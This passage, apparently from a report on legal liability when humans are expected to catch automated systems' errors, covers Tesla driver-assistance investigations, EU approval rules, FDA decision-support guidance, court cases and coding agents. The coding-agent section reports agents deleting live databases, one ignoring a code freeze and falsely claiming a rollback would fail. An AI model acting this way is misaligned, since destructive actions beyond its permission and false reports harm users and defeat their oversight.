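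Tesla did not agree with the analysis, but in December 2023 it recalled just over two million cars, nearly all the Teslas in the United States. The filing described the defect as controls that "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse", not as a fault in the steering or braking. The fix was a software update that added more prominent alerts, extra checks on drivers who used Autopilot away from highways, and suspensions for those who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

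In April 2024 NHTSA closed the investigation and opened another into whether the update worked. Part of the remedy took effect only if the owner opted in, and drivers could easily reverse it, so that part is unlikely to do much about inattentive drivers. The agency soon counted 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. That number, among two million cars, does not show that the remedy failed, since nobody expected it to prevent every crash. A proper test would compare crashes per mile, or lapses of attention, before and after the update.

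### Full Self-Driving and traffic violations

NHTSA has since opened two investigations into FSD that raise a different question, whether even a diligent driver has a fair chance to catch its errors.

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by Teslas using Full Self-Driving (*Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged*, 2025). It covers about 2.9 million cars and 58 reported incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Most of the reports describe cars that drove through red lights or moved into lanes for oncoming traffic. At least some of the cars that ran red lights had first stopped completely. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested a repeatable error, and Tesla has since taken action to address it.

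The agency accepts that the driver is responsible for obeying traffic laws, but it is examining whether FSD's unexpected moves "forestall the driver's supervision" and whether drivers had any warning or enough time to respond. If two cars approach each other at 30 miles an hour and one swerves into the other's lane, they come 40 metres closer in the 1.5 seconds the driver takes to react. Even a driver who was watching the road the whole time could be too late. An error like that would also be a defect under the attentive-overseer test, and Tesla could not defend it by citing the manual.

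By December 2025, NHTSA knew of 62 complaints, 14 reports from Tesla and four media reports, according to Stocktwits' *Tesla Faces Tough Questions From US Regulator As FSD Probe Widens*. By January, the agency had asked Tesla for the company's own records. Tesla (2026) requested more time, partly because keyword searches had returned many irrelevant records and it still had to check 8,313 by hand. It received an extension to 23 February.

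Even a complete set of those records would not reliably show how often drivers catch the system's errors, because a driver who brakes in time for a red light often has no reason to complain.

### Full Self-Driving and poor visibility

Tesla's FSD relies on cameras alone. When glare, fog or dust obscures their view, software is supposed to detect the problem and alert the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reviewed nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which the system gave no alert or gave one only immediately before impact. The agency found more crashes of the same kind in Tesla's responses, and in each of these FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

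Tesla concluded that a later update to the detection software might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. Limits in how Tesla labelled its data may have hidden other crashes.

In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded its investigation of Tesla's FSD to an *engineering analysis*, its more detailed second stage. This stage typically precedes a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, and the analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA (2026) said it would assess whether the system can detect the degradation and alert the driver "with sufficient time to respond".

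A driver can see fog but does not know how much of the road it hides from the cameras, and FSD may keep steering smoothly until it reaches a car it has not detected. The driver has to estimate what the cameras can detect, and the alert is the main help in doing so. In 2024 Tesla changed the alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla in July to explain that change and supply any tests of its effect on drivers. The agency also requested a list of every form of misuse Tesla had considered when designing FSD, what Tesla had done about each, and any data on how quickly drivers react. A careful engineer would need largely the same records to justify a controllability rating. Good answers would be strong evidence in Tesla's favor.

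In the same letter, NHTSA listed 15 examples of publicity and asked Tesla whether each implied more than the system can do. In one, a driver asked whether a new version allowed texting at the wheel, and Elon Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". Another was a video of someone making espresso while the car drove. NHTSA treats such messages as evidence of how drivers will behave, much as a jury may consider advertising when it decides what consumers expected. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August.

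Pressure on the regulator grew during the autumn. After people filmed 43 Tesla drivers asleep, a congressman asked the regulator whether Tesla's driver monitoring works, as Popa reported in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (2026). The films show that the monitoring can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because nobody counted the drivers who were awake.

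Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, described two Teslas that stopped in live freeway lanes with driver assistance engaged. Other vehicles hit them, and both drivers died. Tesla had blacked out the account of each crash and the software version in its reports to NHTSA, as confidential business information. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, raised the same concern about redactions in November. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether the stops were product errors or safety responses that went badly wrong after the system judged that the drivers were no longer responding.

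### Driver monitoring as a condition of approval

American makers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator, NHTSA, checks them once they are on the road. NHTSA therefore addressed Autopilot's driver monitoring only after hundreds of crashes. In Europe, an authority must approve a vehicle type before it goes on the road, and UN Regulation 171 makes driver monitoring a condition of approval for Level 2 systems.

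Under the regulation's original 2024 text, the car must track both the driver's hands and the driver's eyes. If the driver looks away, it must respond in stages:

| Time since the driver looked away, at the latest | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Asks the driver to look at the road |
| 8 seconds | Repeats the request more insistently, with a sound or vibration |
| 13 seconds | Tells the driver to take control immediately |
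| 18 seconds | Begins to bring itself to a safe stop |

At 30 miles an hour, the car travels 67 metres before it must give the first alert and about 240 metres before it must begin to stop. These alerts, like those IIHS calls for, can shorten a long lapse in attention but not a brief glance at a shop window. The monitor also cannot detect whether a driver facing the road is thinking about it, as UNECE acknowledges in the introduction.

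Other requirements address the problems in the American investigations more directly. The maker must take effective measures against reasonably foreseeable misuse and design the system so that drivers can control its actions, allowing for their reaction time. It must document any conditions the system cannot detect and satisfy the authority that the system is safe despite them. It may not describe the product in a way that misleads customers about its abilities. The drafters also recognized that drivers supervise a system less as it gets better. A maker whose only safeguard was the assumption of a perfect driver would fail these requirements, so the regulation is in principle an actual-overseer test.

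How strict the regulation is in practice depends on the evidence that authorities accept. When UNECE's working group discussed expanding it in January 2026, China's representative asked whether anyone had evaluated the safety of the earlier versions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026). The official leading the drafting replied that each new version added uses and was not meant to correct safety problems. Norway welcomed the draft's stronger driver monitoring but worried that letting drivers take their hands off the wheel while the car decided on maneuvers by itself would bring these systems too close to automated driving.

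### The dispute over Tesla's system in Europe

Tesla's FSD does both things that worried Norway. On 10 April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved it for use in the Netherlands under a European Union procedure for technology that does not fit existing rules. Other member states may recognize the approval or wait for a vote on extending it to the whole EU.

RDW tested FSD for more than a year and a half. It says that drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must be able to take over immediately, and that the car monitors their eyes and whether their hands are available. RDW believes this strict monitoring makes FSD safer than other driver-assistance systems, and that using FSD correctly contributes to road safety. It also warns against judging the European version by American crashes, because the software differs.

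The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group in Brussels, wants the process paused. In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), it argues that monitoring cannot fully make up for the attention drivers lose as a system improves. It also cites Jennifer Homendy, head of the NTSB, who said after an investigation of two fatal crashes involving Ford's hands-free system that such systems are mainly a convenience. In a later letter to transport ministers, ETSC said no public evidence supports RDW's claim of a safety benefit.

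RDW's claim depends heavily on drivers using the system "correctly". A system that is safe under that condition passes the attentive-overseer test, but the dispute is about how drivers will use it after six months. RDW may have data on that, but Popa reported that it has kept its safety review confidential at Tesla's request. *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts* (The News International, 2026) reports that a Reuters investigation in October found the evidence for the system thinner than Tesla had claimed.

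Nordic regulators had reservations about the system's name, its handling of speed limits and its behavior on icy roads, according to EVMagz. Tesla has made concessions on the first two. The system is now called Tesla Assisted Driving, and in November RDW approved a change that cut the maximum it can exceed the speed limit by from 50% to 10%, as Afonso reported in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (2026).

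The lower speed makes the system's errors easier to catch. Where the limit is 50 kilometres an hour, the new margin allows 55, down from 75. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 40 metres to stop from 55, compared with about 62 from 75. The new name may help too, though drivers' experience of the system probably matters more.

Extending the approval requires votes from at least 15 of the 27 member states, which must together represent 65% of the Union's population. Italy's support in November brought the number to 12, according to *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval* (Prior, 2026). The committee may vote on 15 December (ETSC, *Q&A*, 2026). If it agrees, the European Commission will also have to seek matching changes to Regulation 171, so a decision about one company's car could determine when other makers may rely on drivers.

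## Clinical decision support and the clinician's independent review

Carmakers that rely on drivers to catch errors must still meet vehicle safety rules, but American medical software makers that rely on clinicians to do so can sometimes avoid device regulation altogether. Congress made this possible in December 2016 with the 21st Century Cures Act, which took some decision support software out of the legal definition of a medical device.

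### The four criteria

Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act sets four criteria, and software must meet all of them. The maker must intend the software:

1. not to acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements from the body;
2. to display, analyze or print medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as clinical studies and practice guidelines;
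3. to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease; and
4. to enable that professional to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that the maker does not intend the professional to rely primarily on any of them when deciding about an individual patient.

The first criterion keeps AI that reads mammograms under regulation, however carefully a doctor checks its output. The third limits the exemption to professionals, so software that gives the same advice to patients is still a device.

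The fourth criterion concerns whether the maker intends clinicians to be able to review the software's recommendations independently and makes that review possible. The maker does not have to prove that clinicians actually do it. In nonbinding guidance, the FDA recommends telling clinicians what the software is for, which inputs it uses, how the maker developed and tested the algorithm, and whether any of the patient's data are missing or unexpected. It also says some makers may need to run usability tests.

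This is close to the attentive-overseer test, because the maker gets credit for a review clinicians could do, whether or not they do it. The FDA departs from that test when it refuses to exempt software for urgent decisions, because it is considering how people behave under time pressure. The advice about unexpected data could also help real overseers. A dosing program that followed it might have flagged the 154-kilogram weight before the doctor accepted the dose.

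The health secretary can bring exempt software back under device regulation after finding that it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. A court can also still find exempt software defective. Mello and Guha (2024) explain in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* that federal law blocks state injury claims over certain devices that the FDA has already reviewed. A maker whose software never went through a review presumably cannot use that defense.

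### What changed in January 2026

The FDA published its first final guidance on these criteria in September 2022 and replaced it in January 2026:

| | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Single recommendation | Fails the third criterion, so the software is a device | Still fails, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
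| Risk score for a disease | Fails the third criterion | Can qualify for the same leniency, unless the risk is immediate |
| Urgent decision | Fails the third and fourth criteria | Fails the fourth |
| Automation bias | A reason for both criteria, and likelier with a single answer | A reason for the fourth criterion only, with no mention of single answers |
| Description of the algorithm | A summary of its logic or methods | A summary of the general approach, which could include its logic or methods |

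The law firm Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) calls the treatment of single recommendations the most consequential change. But the FDA has not changed its reading of the statute, so software that gives one specific answer is still legally a device, and the agency could resume enforcement without new legislation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA has also not defined "clinically appropriate".

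The change on urgent decisions makes less difference than the table might suggest, because software that fails even one criterion is a device. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a set of slides for an FDA webinar, confirms that urgency still counts under the fourth criterion. A program that predicts a patient's long-term risk of a heart attack from facts such as blood pressure and smoking can now escape enforcement, but one that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours cannot.

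In 2022 the FDA had reasoned that a doctor who sees only one answer is more likely to accept it without considering other information. *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance*, by the law firm King & Spalding, objected that the statute covers any software that supports or provides recommendations and doesn't prohibit giving just one. Other critics complained that makers had to invent choices where clinical guidelines pointed to a single option. That complaint was reasonable, because adding treatments that no doctor would choose is unlikely to make anyone think harder. Even so, the FDA dropped its warning about single answers without offering evidence against it.

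The dosing program may be one of the products to benefit. It recommends one dose, so it was a device under the 2022 guidance. The program's maker can now argue that only one dose is clinically appropriate for a drug with a standard dose by weight. If the decision is not urgent and the doctor can see the inputs and the formula, the FDA would probably not regulate the program.

### A kidney program, a sepsis alarm and an opaque model

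One of the FDA's examples of exempt software lists treatment options for end-stage kidney disease. It identifies the practice guidelines it uses, shows how the patient's details match their criteria, and notes any missing information. The doctor has time to read the guidelines and could reach the same list without the program.

Software that searches patients' records for signs of sepsis and sounds an alarm is a device. It gives a specific diagnosis and supports an urgent decision, so it fails the third and fourth criteria. A nurse could check the same records, but might not have time to do so before having to act.

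An opaque model that gives readable reasons is harder to classify. The FDA describes software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, based on the patient's records and the radiologist's report. The maker trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinics. The software fails the fourth criterion because the maker does not adequately disclose the inputs or describe the data, and does not tell the doctor which variables most influenced a recommendation.

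Suppose the maker corrects the first two problems and adds a short explanation to each recommendation. The software recommends an ultrasound for one patient and lists three reasons: dense breast tissue, a mother who had breast cancer, and an earlier biopsy. Her doctor can confirm all three facts, but not that they led the model to its recommendation or that together they justify an ultrasound. No guideline or study connects these facts to the need for an ultrasound.

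The maker could argue that a summary of the model's general approach is enough, because the FDA now asks only for that and lists machine learning as one such approach. The maker could also publish the model's test results. But if the model is right 95% of the time, about five patients in every 100 will get wrong advice, and the doctor can't tell from the test results which five. To find them, the doctor would have to work out the right answer separately for each patient.

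The statute requires that the doctor be able to review "the basis for such recommendations", and a plausible explanation may not give the real basis. Another of the FDA's examples supports a strict reading. In it, software that ranks depression treatments is a device partly because the maker does not give doctors the full studies behind the ranking. On a strict reading, the opaque model is also a device, although none of the FDA's examples covers this exact case.

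### The learned intermediary rule

A maker normally has to warn the people its product might hurt. For prescription drugs and devices, most American states apply the *learned intermediary rule*, under which the maker meets this duty by adequately warning the physician. The physician knows the patient, weighs the risks and decides what to pass on. The Third Restatement makes an exception where the maker has reason to know that no clinician will be in a position to reduce the risk, as in some mass vaccination programs.

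The rule covers only warnings. A patient can still sue the maker over a defective design, a manufacturing defect, or an inadequate warning to the physician, and the physician can still be liable for malpractice. Telling doctors to "always verify the dose" therefore protects the maker only against claims about warnings, at most.

It is doubtful whether the rule fits software that advises on each patient. A doctor can learn the risks on a drug's label once and use that knowledge with many patients. Unlike a drug, decision support software also advises the doctor on which patients should receive a treatment, so it influences the judgment that is supposed to protect them.

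The rule works reasonably well for general limits that a doctor can act on, such as "not tested in children", but badly for individual errors. A general warning that the program may be wrong does not help the doctor recognize the patient whose weight was recorded in pounds. A message such as "154 kilograms is unusual for this patient's height; check the unit" would help, but the maker would have to change the software to produce it. Under the Third Restatement's general approach to design, a maker that can reasonably make such a change may not rely on a warning instead.

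The learned intermediary rule also may not cover this software, because the Third Restatement's version applies only to products that people can legally obtain only by prescription, and hospitals buy software without one. A maker that treats its product as exempt from device regulation would also have a weak claim to a rule for medical devices. Courts could still extend the rule by analogy, and the RISE Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would protect AI developers on a similar theory.

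### Malpractice when the advice is right or wrong

According to Mello and Guha, courts generally judge malpractice by what other specialists would have done. A patient who sues a physician over software advice has to show that it was unreasonable to follow it, or unreasonable to reject it:

| | Doctor follows the advice | Doctor rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | No injury from an error | Liable if a reasonable doctor would have followed it |
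| Advice is wrong | Liable if a reasonable doctor would have noticed | The doctor has caught the error |

The doctor who accepted 2,310 milligrams would probably lose, because a look at the patient or the chart would have exposed the mistake. A doctor is harder to blame when a model works well for most patients but badly for a group the doctor has no reason to suspect. Mello and Guha found that such differences in performance make it difficult to prove that the doctor should have known. The patient may then be unable to recover damages from anyone, because the doctor acted reasonably and nobody can identify the flaw in the software.

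Rejecting correct advice carries a different risk. Mello's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* describes a hypothetical nurse whose hospital uses an AI system that scans patients' records every 15 minutes and sends an alert when it estimates a sepsis risk of 25% or more. If the estimates are accurate, three out of four patients at exactly 25% do not have sepsis. A nurse who dismisses one of these alerts will usually be right, but a lawsuit will almost always concern a patient who did have sepsis, and the hospital's records will contain the alert.

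The choice that best protects a doctor from liability also changes as software becomes common. As long as most specialists work without it, a doctor who sticks to conventional treatment is fairly safe from liability, even when the program correctly recommends something unusual. Once most specialists follow the software, a doctor who overrules it will find that decision harder to justify. Fear of liability would then discourage the independent review that the federal exemption relies on. The risk depends largely on how jurors see these choices, which researchers have studied with mock trials.

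### The order that started the next morning

The most informative American case on clinical software involves an ordinary ordering system without AI. Michael Taylor, 25, had his gallbladder removed at a Virginia hospital on April 5, 2016. He had sleep apnea, so his surgeon, Alexandria Booth, wanted a monitor to track his blood oxygen continuously overnight and sound an alarm if it fell.

Booth entered the order at 4:34 p.m. in software made by Cerner. From the menus she chose "daily" for frequency and "once" for recurrence. She did not know that "once" moved the start time to 10 a.m. the next day, a default that the hospital had set to suit its pharmacy. The entry screen still showed 4:34 p.m., and the hospital could not change that display.

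A second screen, which listed her orders for approval, did show the 10 a.m. start. But the order was the last of 30, and Booth would have had to scroll through several screens to read all their details. She signed all 30 together, as the software allowed. Taylor had no continuous monitoring that night. At about 10:30 the next morning, Booth found him unresponsive, with brain damage from lack of oxygen.

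Taylor's grandmother, Ruby Lowe, settled with the hospital and Booth's employer, and sued Cerner for $50 million. The trial judge ruled for Cerner without a trial. In *Ruby Lowe v. Cerner Corporation* (2022), the Fourth Circuit reversed that decision by two votes to one and sent the design and warning claims to a jury. The court decided only that a jury could find the software defective. Its opinion is unpublished, so it does not bind later courts.

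Senior Judge Keenan, writing for the majority, identified two possible design defects: the misleading start time and the ability to approve orders without seeing their details. Lowe's experts had cited industry usability standards for such software. The software's government certification for safer design did not defeat the claim, because under Virginia law a design can also be defective if it violates industry standards or fails to meet reasonable consumer expectations.

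Booth's failure to notice the start time did not defeat the claim either. Lowe did not have to rule out mistakes by Booth, the nurses or the hospital. To escape liability by blaming others, Cerner had to prove that somebody else's negligence caused the injury without Cerner contributing "in the slightest degree". In Virginia, each party whose negligence contributes to a single injury is liable for all of it, whereas Florida generally makes each party pay only its own share.

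On the warning claim, the majority relied on a 2009 complaint from another hospital, where Cerner's software had delayed a patient's first dose until the next day. Cerner responded by brightening the start time on that hospital's screens. The court held that Cerner had a duty to warn Booth as a user, not only the hospital that bought the software. The learned intermediary rule would not have helped Cerner much, since it requires a warning to the physician, and Booth never received one.

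Judge Wilkinson, dissenting, thought Cerner was in the case only because it had money. The correct time was on the second screen, nurses had missed a check of Taylor's vital signs, and the staff had not acted on the anesthesiologist's separate note asking for the same monitoring. He also noted that the hospital had used the software for six years with one accident, and worried that such lawsuits would discourage useful products.

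The argument about causes is serious, because even a correct order might not have reached the bedside. One accident in six years is weaker evidence of safety, because most delayed orders would do no harm and would never count as accidents. Nobody can tell from that record how often the software changed a start time or how often doctors noticed. Under the attentive-overseer test, Cerner would have had a strong defense, since a doctor who read every line would have seen the 10 a.m. start. The majority instead let a jury consider how doctors actually use a list of 30 orders.

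### When a contract assigns the decision to the clinic

Makers have had more success when a contract clearly left the decision to clinicians. Joshua Sampson, 29, went to a clinic in Alabama in 2015 because his father had died of a congenital heart defect. Staff ran tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise, a Texas company whose software labeled each result "normal" or "abnormal". The ultrasound measurements came back normal. One of the clinic's doctors later testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound film itself. Sampson's mother recalled a nurse practitioner telling him, in effect, that he was healthy. He died 17 days later from an inherited heart condition.

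In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* (Alabama Supreme Court, 2023), a patient's widow lost her negligence claim against HeartWise for several reasons. One, according to the law-firm article *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, was that the license left the clinic with final responsibility for interpreting scans and making diagnoses. Her negligence claim against the doctors survived on a procedural ground, so the ruling does not establish whether they should have questioned the report.

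Her fraud claim against HeartWise survived too. The company told the court that it sold a screening program, not a diagnostic one, but it had promised in its brochure to eliminate "months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis". The court found substantial evidence that Sampson had reasonably relied on HeartWise's statements about the program. A license can therefore protect a maker from one claim while the maker's advertising exposes it to another, much as Tesla's publicity has made it harder for the company to rely on its manual.

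Few other decisions exist. Mello and Guha reviewed 803 cases and found 51 decisions worth studying that involved physical injuries from AI and other software, and not all of those were medical. Patients often lost because they could show that the software had made an error but could not identify the design flaw behind it. Identifying the flaw is harder still with AI, because even its maker may not understand its inner workings.

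Some courts have also refused to treat software as a "product", which can rule out a product liability claim before the court considers the clinician's role. Hogan Lovells' *LS&HC Horizons 2023* (2023) reports that most American decisions support this view, but describes the question as unsettled after *Lowe*.

### The case for relying on clinicians

Clinicians are better placed than most overseers to catch an AI product's errors. They have years of training, and carelessness could lead to a malpractice suit or the loss of their license. They can also have information that the software lacks. Kusterbeck quotes an expert's example of an emergency patient with early sepsis and borderline vital signs. An AI system might approve the patient for discharge, but the patient may "just not look right" to an experienced doctor. Research on human-AI teams suggests that oversight is most useful in cases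 like this.

Doctors have always consulted textbooks and guidelines that contain mistakes, and nobody expects the FDA to approve these texts. If the agency had to review every program that matched a patient to a guideline, hospitals would get fewer programs, and get them later. This also seems a good practical reason to exempt the kidney program, since a doctor can check every step it takes.

But a medical license doesn't certify that a doctor can spot software errors. In the mammography experiment, even very experienced radiologists missed more than half of the wrong suggestions. Radiologists who never meet the patient, and night doctors who take over thirty patients at once, are also less able to rely on knowing the patient to catch errors.

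The FDA's rule on urgent decisions depends on how soon the patient needs a decision, not on how busy the doctor is, so it misses some cases in which doctors lack time for review. Suppose a doctor receives 40 non-urgent recommendations a day and needs three minutes to review the basis of each. Reviewing them all would take two hours, which few doctors can spare. The software could still meet the fourth criterion, even though its maker could easily foresee that doctors would accept many recommendations without reviewing their basis.

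Mello and Guha advise hospitals buying decision support software to estimate how often it will be wrong, how likely someone is to notice in time, and how much harm a missed error would do. Together, these factors determine the residual risk. They also suggest contracts in which the developer pays for errors in the software's output and the hospital pays for misuse. Such a contract would give the developer a reason to reduce errors and the hospital a reason to give its doctors time to look for them.

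## Coding agents and the user's approval

A hospital may be able to negotiate over who pays when its software makes an error. But most users of coding agents accept the supplier's standard terms, which make them responsible for checking the agent's work. How much they can check depends on the kind of error.

An agent may write faulty code, which a developer reviews and adds to a product. The fault can stay there for months before it hurts anyone, and tests or colleagues may find it in the meantime. An agent may also take a harmful action, such as deleting the live customer database in the invented example. That damage is immediate, so the user has to catch the error before the action runs. The user may have approved the action a second earlier, or allowed it weeks earlier by changing a setting.

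### What the user can see

A coding agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program around it. The model produces a request, such as to run a command or edit a file. The program checks the request against a list of rules, then runs it, blocks it or prompts the user for approval. Approved commands often run with the user's access rights, so if the user can delete the live database, the agent probably can too.

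| Control | When the person decides | What the person sees | What is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt | Just before the action | The command, often with a short description | What the command will affect |
| Standing permission | During setup, or after choosing not to be asked again | A category of actions | Every later action in that category |
| Code review | After the agent writes the code and before release | Each added or deleted line, and any test results | Missing safeguards, and effects elsewhere in the program |

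When a coding agent asks for approval to delete "customers-2", the user can judge the request only if they remember which of two databases is live. A request to run a script called "cleanup" is even harder to judge, because the deletion is hidden inside the script. The supplier could make the first request much more useful by having the agent look up and show facts about the database, such as that it holds 48,000 records and received its last order two minutes ago.

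Standing permissions that look harmless separately can combine in ways nobody intended. Suppose a developer lets the agent edit files in the project folder and run the project's tests, both without asking. The agent can then run any command without approval, because the tests are files in that folder and it can write the command into one of them. A *sandbox*, which limits the files and network connections that the agent's commands can reach, removes most of this risk, as long as the password for the live database is not inside it.

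Code review gives the developer more time and more to look at than a permission request does, and developers seem to read code more critically. Review works less well for catching what is missing. A reviewer can easily read 300 correct lines without noticing that none of them handles a broken sensor.

### Replit's deleted database

Replit sells a service that uses an AI agent to build applications and then hosts them. NDTV reported that in July 2025 the agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI, during his 12-day coding experiment with the service. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the program. According to SFist (2025), the agent had also disregarded an instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

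The agent then called the deletion a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and said it had "panicked". These messages are weak evidence of what went wrong, because a language model's explanation of its own mistake is more generated text. The agent also falsely told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns the system to an earlier state, would not work, but he recovered the data himself, as Fortune (2025) reported.

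In posts quoted by The Stack, Lemkin asked how anyone could use a tool for live systems "if it ignores all orders". Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, did not blame him and said the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". Masad offered a refund and promised an investigation. He also announced automatic separation of live and development databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can only plan.

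The agent issued the deletion in error, but Replit's permissions let it reach live data. An instruction typed into the chat only makes the model more likely to comply. If the surrounding program had enforced the freeze, it would have blocked the command whatever the model produced. Lemkin did not wrongly approve the command, because the agent never asked him to approve it. Replit would therefore have trouble defending the product even under the attentive-overseer test. The interface also created a risk, because a user who believed its message about rollback might have given up on recoverable data.

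The fixes Masad listed look like reasonable alternative designs. American federal courts generally do not admit later repairs as proof of a defect, because doing so could discourage companies from making them. The courts may admit the repairs to show that a safer design was feasible, if the company denies that it was.

### Amazon and Kiro

The Financial Times reported, in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, that Amazon's cloud business had a 13-hour interruption to one of its systems in mid-December 2025. Four unnamed people told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". Kiro reportedly had the access rights of the engineer using it, which were broader than expected.

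Amazon disputes much of this. It attributes the interruption to "user error", specifically a role with misconfigured access rights, and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud costs, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted Amazon about it. Amazon also denies the newspaper's claim that a second incident affected its cloud business.

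Amazon told the newspaper it was a "coincidence" that AI tools were involved. Gizmodo replied that a person could have made the same error, but that in this case an AI agent did.

Amazon's explanation shows that the permissions were wrong, but the agent's output may also have been wrong. If the Financial Times's sources are correct, the agent replaced a whole environment that people were using, and a careful engineer with the same access might have made a smaller change. In that case, the outage would not have happened without both mistakes. A badly configured role does not rule out a defect in Kiro, just as George McGee's speeding did not rule out one in Autopilot. The maker of an agent can foresee that some customers will give it too much access.

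Amazon makes Kiro and employed the engineers, so it bore the loss whether the tool or the engineers were at fault. Calling the incident a user error mainly protects the product's reputation. Afterwards, Amazon began requiring a colleague to review access to live systems, which should help with mistakes by both people and agents.

### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations and payments. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding agent Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working on a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. Crane wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent deleted the company's live database and its backups with a single request to Railway, the company that hosted them. The deletion took about nine seconds, according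 to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reported that Crane criticized Cursor but blamed Railway's design more than the model's behavior. Railway's system accepted the deletion without confirmation. It kept the backups on the same storage volume as the live data, so one request removed both. The access token, a kind of password for programs, worked across environments, which let an agent with a task in staging reach the live system. Crane added that Railway had been encouraging customers to use coding agents. PocketOS began rebuilding its records by hand, but Crane and Railway have since said the data is back.

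The agent's output was wrong here too, and nobody could have stopped it in nine seconds. The main weakness was in the permissions and in Railway's API. A confirmation step might not have helped much if the agent could have confirmed its own request. Keeping the backups elsewhere would have helped no matter who sent the request, even a tired employee or a thief. It is also hard to name one responsible maker, because Anthropic supplied the model, Cursor the agent and Railway the storage, and each could say that another should have prevented the loss.

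### Is software a product?

A company that loses its data this way would struggle to bring a product liability claim in the United States. It would first have to persuade the court that the agent is a product, and American courts have often refused to treat software as one.

The Third Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property sold for use or consumption. Other things qualify if people distribute and use them similarly enough. Much of the disagreement over what qualifies is about information. In 1991 a federal appeals court in California rejected a product liability claim by two people who became severely ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but suggested that software that fails to do what its designers intended might be one. In 2020 another appeals court held that an algorithm for estimating whether defendants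 were safe to release before trial was not a product under New Jersey law. But in 2025, in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the maker of the Character.AI chatbot app to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed.

On this reasoning, a harmful action is easier to treat as a product failure than bad advice is. A developer who copies a faulty line of code from an agent's answer is a little like the reader of the mushroom book. An agent that deletes a database does more than convey an idea, because the deletion happens without anyone reading and following its output. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) argues more generally that AI largely resembles traditional products and that tort law needs targeted changes, not a new system.

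If the agent is not a product, its owner can still sue the supplier for negligence.

### Purely financial losses

Both product liability and negligence claims can fail under the *economic loss rule*, which generally requires someone who has suffered only financial harm from a defective product to rely on the contract rather than sue in tort. The US Supreme Court applied the rule in 1986 to turbines that had malfunctioned on four supertankers. The turbines had damaged only themselves, so the companies that had chartered the ships could not use product liability to recover repair costs and lost income. Most states have some version of the rule.

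The rule is sensible because a business that buys a tool can estimate what a breakdown would cost and can bargain for a warranty, buy insurance or keep a spare, whereas a cyclist cannot negotiate with the maker of every car on the road.

Damage to property other than the product is an exception, and the owner of a deleted database could argue that customer records are not part of the coding agent. The supplier would answer that data is not tangible property. Courts have disagreed on a similar point in cases about insurance policies that covered only physical damage. A court might also hold that data loss is a risk the contract should have dealt with. The EU directive also excludes the loss if the data was used for professional purposes.

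### What the contract leaves

The customer's remaining claim is usually under the contract. Anthropic and OpenAI tell users in their documentation to review what their agents produce. Standard terms for commercial software also typically disclaim warranties, exclude lost profits, and limit the supplier's liability to roughly what the customer paid over the previous year.

Suppose a company pays $100 a month for a coding agent, and the agent deletes the company's records. The company spends $30,000 restoring them and loses $250,000 in sales. If the contract limits liability to one year's fees, the company could recover at most $1,200 of its $280,000 loss. A lawsuit would cost more than that, so the company may get no more than a refund and an apology.

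American courts usually enforce such limits between businesses. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Commercial Code for sales of goods, and courts often apply it to software. Under the code, a limit on damages for personal injury from consumer goods is presumed unfair, but a limit on damages for commercial losses is not.

These terms give the supplier of a coding agent little financial reason to prevent an expensive deletion, though it may still fear losing customers. Masad's quick response to Lemkin suggests that this fear can prompt a supplier to act, at least when the customer has a large audience.

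### When the agent uses a bank password

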